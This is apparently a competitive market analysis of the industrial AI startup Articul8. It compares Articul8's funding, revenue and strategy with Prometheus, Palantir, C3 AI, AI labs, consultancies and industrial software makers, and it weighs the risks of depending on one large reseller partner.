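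Prometheus is hardly comparable to Articul8. It raised $80 million for each of its about 150 employees, more than Articul8 raised in its whole round. It wants to build an "artificial general engineer" to shorten the design and testing of products such as jet engines, whereas Articul8 does more of its work on equipment that is already running. Bezos and Bajaj would not tell Axios when they will release their first product.

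### How one round distorts the total

The analyst firm BARC (2026) logged 48 deals among data, analytics and AI companies in June 2026, including 36 funding rounds. The 33 rounds with a published amount total about $13.5 billion. Prometheus accounts for 89% of that, and the other 32 rounds raised about $1.5 billion.

The average round was $410 million with Prometheus and $48 million without it. Even the lower average is misleading, because a third of the non-Prometheus money went to SandboxAQ, which combines AI with quantum technology. The median of all 33 rounds was $14 million. Articul8's full $70 million would have been the eighth-largest round on the list.

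That ranking overstates Articul8's standing a little, since many of the others were seed or Series A rounds for much younger companies. Most of BARC's list has nothing to do with industry, and it omits both Articul8 and PhysicsX, which announced their rounds that month. Adding PhysicsX alone would raise the total excluding Prometheus by about a fifth.

### Palantir

Palantir sells software that connects an organisation's data and lets AI models work with it. It builds on other companies' large language models and doesn't develop its own, according to *Palantir's Rocket-Ship Growth* (Peers, 2026). In the first half of 2026, its operations generated $2.1 billion in cash, and it spent only $22 million on capital equipment.

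Gerut (2026) reported in *Palantir's revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion* that Palantir's sales to American companies rose 148% to $984 million in the third quarter of 2026, exceeding its sales to the US government for the first time. This is good evidence that businesses will pay for AI that works with their own data, though many of Palantir's customers are outside heavy industry. Palantir expects revenue of about $8.53 billion for the year, roughly 150 times the $57 million that SiliconANGLE reported as Articul8's forecast.

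Palantir usually starts with a paid pilot and then expands. On its November earnings call, Palantir (2026) described an industrial materials company that spent nearly $3 million on a pilot and then signed a contract worth $29 million a year. Articul8's average customer had signed contracts worth about $3 million in total by January, roughly the cost of that pilot alone. A mid-sized manufacturer may find Articul8 easier to afford.

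Palantir and Articul8 both get access to customers' data by connecting to the systems that already hold it. Palantir organises the data in what it calls an ontology, which works much like Articul8's knowledge graph. Constellation Research's *Palantir US commercial revenue jumps 121% in Q3, ups outlook* credits the ontology with helping Palantir win business from older software vendors. Articul8 also works with EPRI's library and ASME's engineering standards, which could help a customer whose own records are sparse.

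Palantir has far more reach than Articul8. It had 911 customers in the third quarter of 2025 (Mohanty and Panda, 2025, *Palantir shares slide despite strong AI-driven revenue growth*) and has probably added many since. But 84% of its latest quarterly revenue came from the United States. Articul8 may have a better chance in Japan, where it has a local reseller.

Keeping data inside the customer's network no longer sets Articul8 apart from Palantir. Palantir now promotes "sovereign AI", in which customers train open models on their own data and control where they run. It said that Tampa General, a hospital, uses this approach to process sensitive data locally. It also said the defence contractor L3Harris had trained a model that beat its previous, more advanced one within 48 hours and cut costs by 95%. Those results are preliminary and come from Palantir's sales pitch. Still, that pitch is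 now very close to Articul8's, and buyers can get both a data platform and a specialised model from Palantir, the larger company.

### C3 AI

C3 AI has sold AI applications to industrial companies for years, and its falling revenue is a warning for Articul8. Revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $53.2 million, down about 29% from a year earlier, according to Reuters' *C3.ai withdraws full-year forecast as it shifts to new C3 Code* (2026). Even after that drop, C3 AI's revenue for the quarter was almost as much as Articul8 reportedly expects in a year.

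C3 AI's main product is now C3 Code, which builds business applications from a description in ordinary language, and the company no longer sells its older platform and applications separately. Prices start at $1,000 a month, plus charges for computing use, according to EconoTimes' *C3.ai Withdraws Fiscal 2027 Full-Year Guidance as SueWallSt Investigates Potential Claims* (2026). C3 AI says charging by use is meant to increase volume and shorten sales cycles. It also withdrew its forecast of $210–240 million in annual revenue because it could no longer predict sales well, and its shares fell about a third the next day.

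C3 AI has enough cash to get through a difficult year. C3 AI (2026) reported $651.1 million in cash in September, more than Articul8's post-money valuation. But it had an adjusted operating loss of $36.2 million in one quarter. At that rate of loss, Articul8's $70 million would last less than six months.

C3 AI and Articul8 train models in similar ways, but for different jobs. C3 AI's Narwhal is a coding model with no special focus on turbines or power grids. C3 AI suggests that a manufacturer could train a similar model on decades of repair records, and that model would compete directly with Articul8. Narwhal runs on a single AI chip, so a model of that size would be easier to run inside a customer's network than Articul8's Maverick-based energy model, unless Articul8 has shrunk it.

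C3 Code could also hurt Articul8 if it works well. BARC argues that companies will increasingly ask why they should buy packaged software when an AI agent could build it for them. A customer could plausibly build an application that searches maintenance records this way. Connecting old control systems and checking the answers would be harder, and Articul8 has more to offer there.

### AI laboratories, cloud providers and consultancies

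AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell subscriptions and charge developers by the amount of text the models process. Cloud providers charge for computing power, storage and access to models. Kahn reports that the leading laboratories are also interested in industrial customers. Their total revenue would be a poor measure of how much they earn from factories or utilities.

An AI lab has no special access to a refinery's records, but the refinery can connect the lab's general-purpose model to them. A cloud provider may already store much of the data. Both can reach far more companies than Articul8, often through existing contracts. AWS can sell its own AI services to a utility or, if the utility chooses Articul8, earn money from the computing that Articul8 uses.

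Articul8's advantage over the laboratories' hosted models is clearest where data can't leave the site. Someone else can also cut off access to a hosted model. BARC reports that in June 2026 a US export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, and customers outside the United States lost access within hours.

A Japanese manufacturer running Articul8's models on its own machines could have kept using them. It would still have lost any part of the system that sent questions to Fable 5, and a similar order could block future updates from Articul8, which is also an American company.

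Arrakis offers customers another way to avoid dependence on one AI lab. It typically starts with models from OpenAI or Anthropic and later moves the customer to open models, which its chief executive says cuts running costs by roughly 70%. It usually ties about half of its fees to a performance target, so the customer pays less if the software misses it. Articul8 has not announced a similar offer, though one might persuade buyers who doubt its accuracy figures.

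The consultancies Accenture and BCG are also moving into industrial AI. They charge for advice and for the staff who set up a system, so they can sell a project built on almost anyone's software. Accenture is an Articul8 customer and BCG was the technology's first user, but either could recommend a competitor to its clients.

### Industrial software makers

Companies that make design, maintenance and plant software have the best access to the data Articul8 needs. Their software already holds the drawings and work orders, often inside the customer's network, and their sales staff know the engineers who use the software. These companies charge for licences or subscriptions, so they can add an AI assistant to an existing contract and raise the price.

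An established software maker can build its own AI assistant, license one or invest in a startup that makes one. Articul8's June partner licensed one and invested in a startup. Siemens owns shares in PhysicsX. SAP, whose software many large companies use for accounting and purchasing, joined a $60 million Series A for Conduct, a startup that helps businesses run and modernise such systems. These investments suggest that established software makers see a use for outside AI specialists, but the same companies can still develop their own tools.

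Prometheus has a more expensive plan for getting industrial data. Bajaj told Hoffman (2026), in *Jeff Bezos raises $12B for AI that builds things*, that the company creates most of its data itself, and it also uses test results from manufacturers it won't name. Bezos and Bajaj have also been raising money to buy industrial companies. Owning a factory would let Prometheus use the factory's records much more freely than a supplier like Articul8 can expect to, since Articul8 promises customers control of their data.

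### Selling through a larger company

Articul8 had 29 customers in January, and its June partner has thousands. If 2% of 5,000 companies bought a product containing Articul8's models, Articul8 would gain 100 new users. It would earn less from each one than from a direct sale, because the partner would keep part of the price, but it would also spend much less on finding them.

C3 AI's alliance with Baker Hughes, which supplies equipment and services to oil and gas companies, is a useful precedent. Baker Hughes uses C3 AI's software and helps C3 AI reach other energy companies. In a May 2025 release on Business Wire, C3 AI's chief executive, Thomas Siebel, credited the alliance with bringing credibility, access to the market and more than $500 million of revenue from oil, gas and chemicals. Some of the customers behind that revenue might have bought the software without the alliance.

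Investors also sued C3 AI in March 2022, alleging that it had misled them about the partnership and the uptake of its products, according to a company filing reposted by TipRanks. The lawsuit shows how much a company's reputation can depend on one partner, though it doesn't prove that the statements were false.

Articul8 will rely heavily on its partner for revenue from the start. The partner will supply about 18% of revenue if the $57 million forecast already includes the partner's $10 million, and 25% if other customers bring in only $30 million. Its share would rise further if the partner's products sold well and Articul8's direct sales stayed flat.

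A partner that large can push for lower prices. Suppose it eventually pays Articul8 $40 million a year and asks for a 25% discount at renewal. Agreeing would cost Articul8 $10 million a year, but refusing could cost it the whole $40 million. The partner would also know the end customers, who might not notice if another company's models replaced Articul8's.

If the partner replaced Articul8's software, it would have to rebuild and retest its products, and some of its customers might object to changing software they had already approved for use in a plant. The partner's shares in Articul8 would also lose value. The partner could therefore leave most easily before the new products are in wide use.

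Deals in which an investor is also a customer are easier to assess when they are public. The engineering firm Arup invested in Singular Machines, a British company that automates engineering work, and signed a contract to use its software, according to UKAEA, the government fusion research body that Singular Machines came from. Other customers can see that Arup is an investor and ask it what it thinks of the product.

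The partner's identity will also affect who else buys from Articul8. A rival maker of plant software would probably hesitate to build its products on technology partly owned by a competitor, especially if it had to share its product plans. Articul8 could gain thousands of potential users through one software company but then find it harder to sign others.
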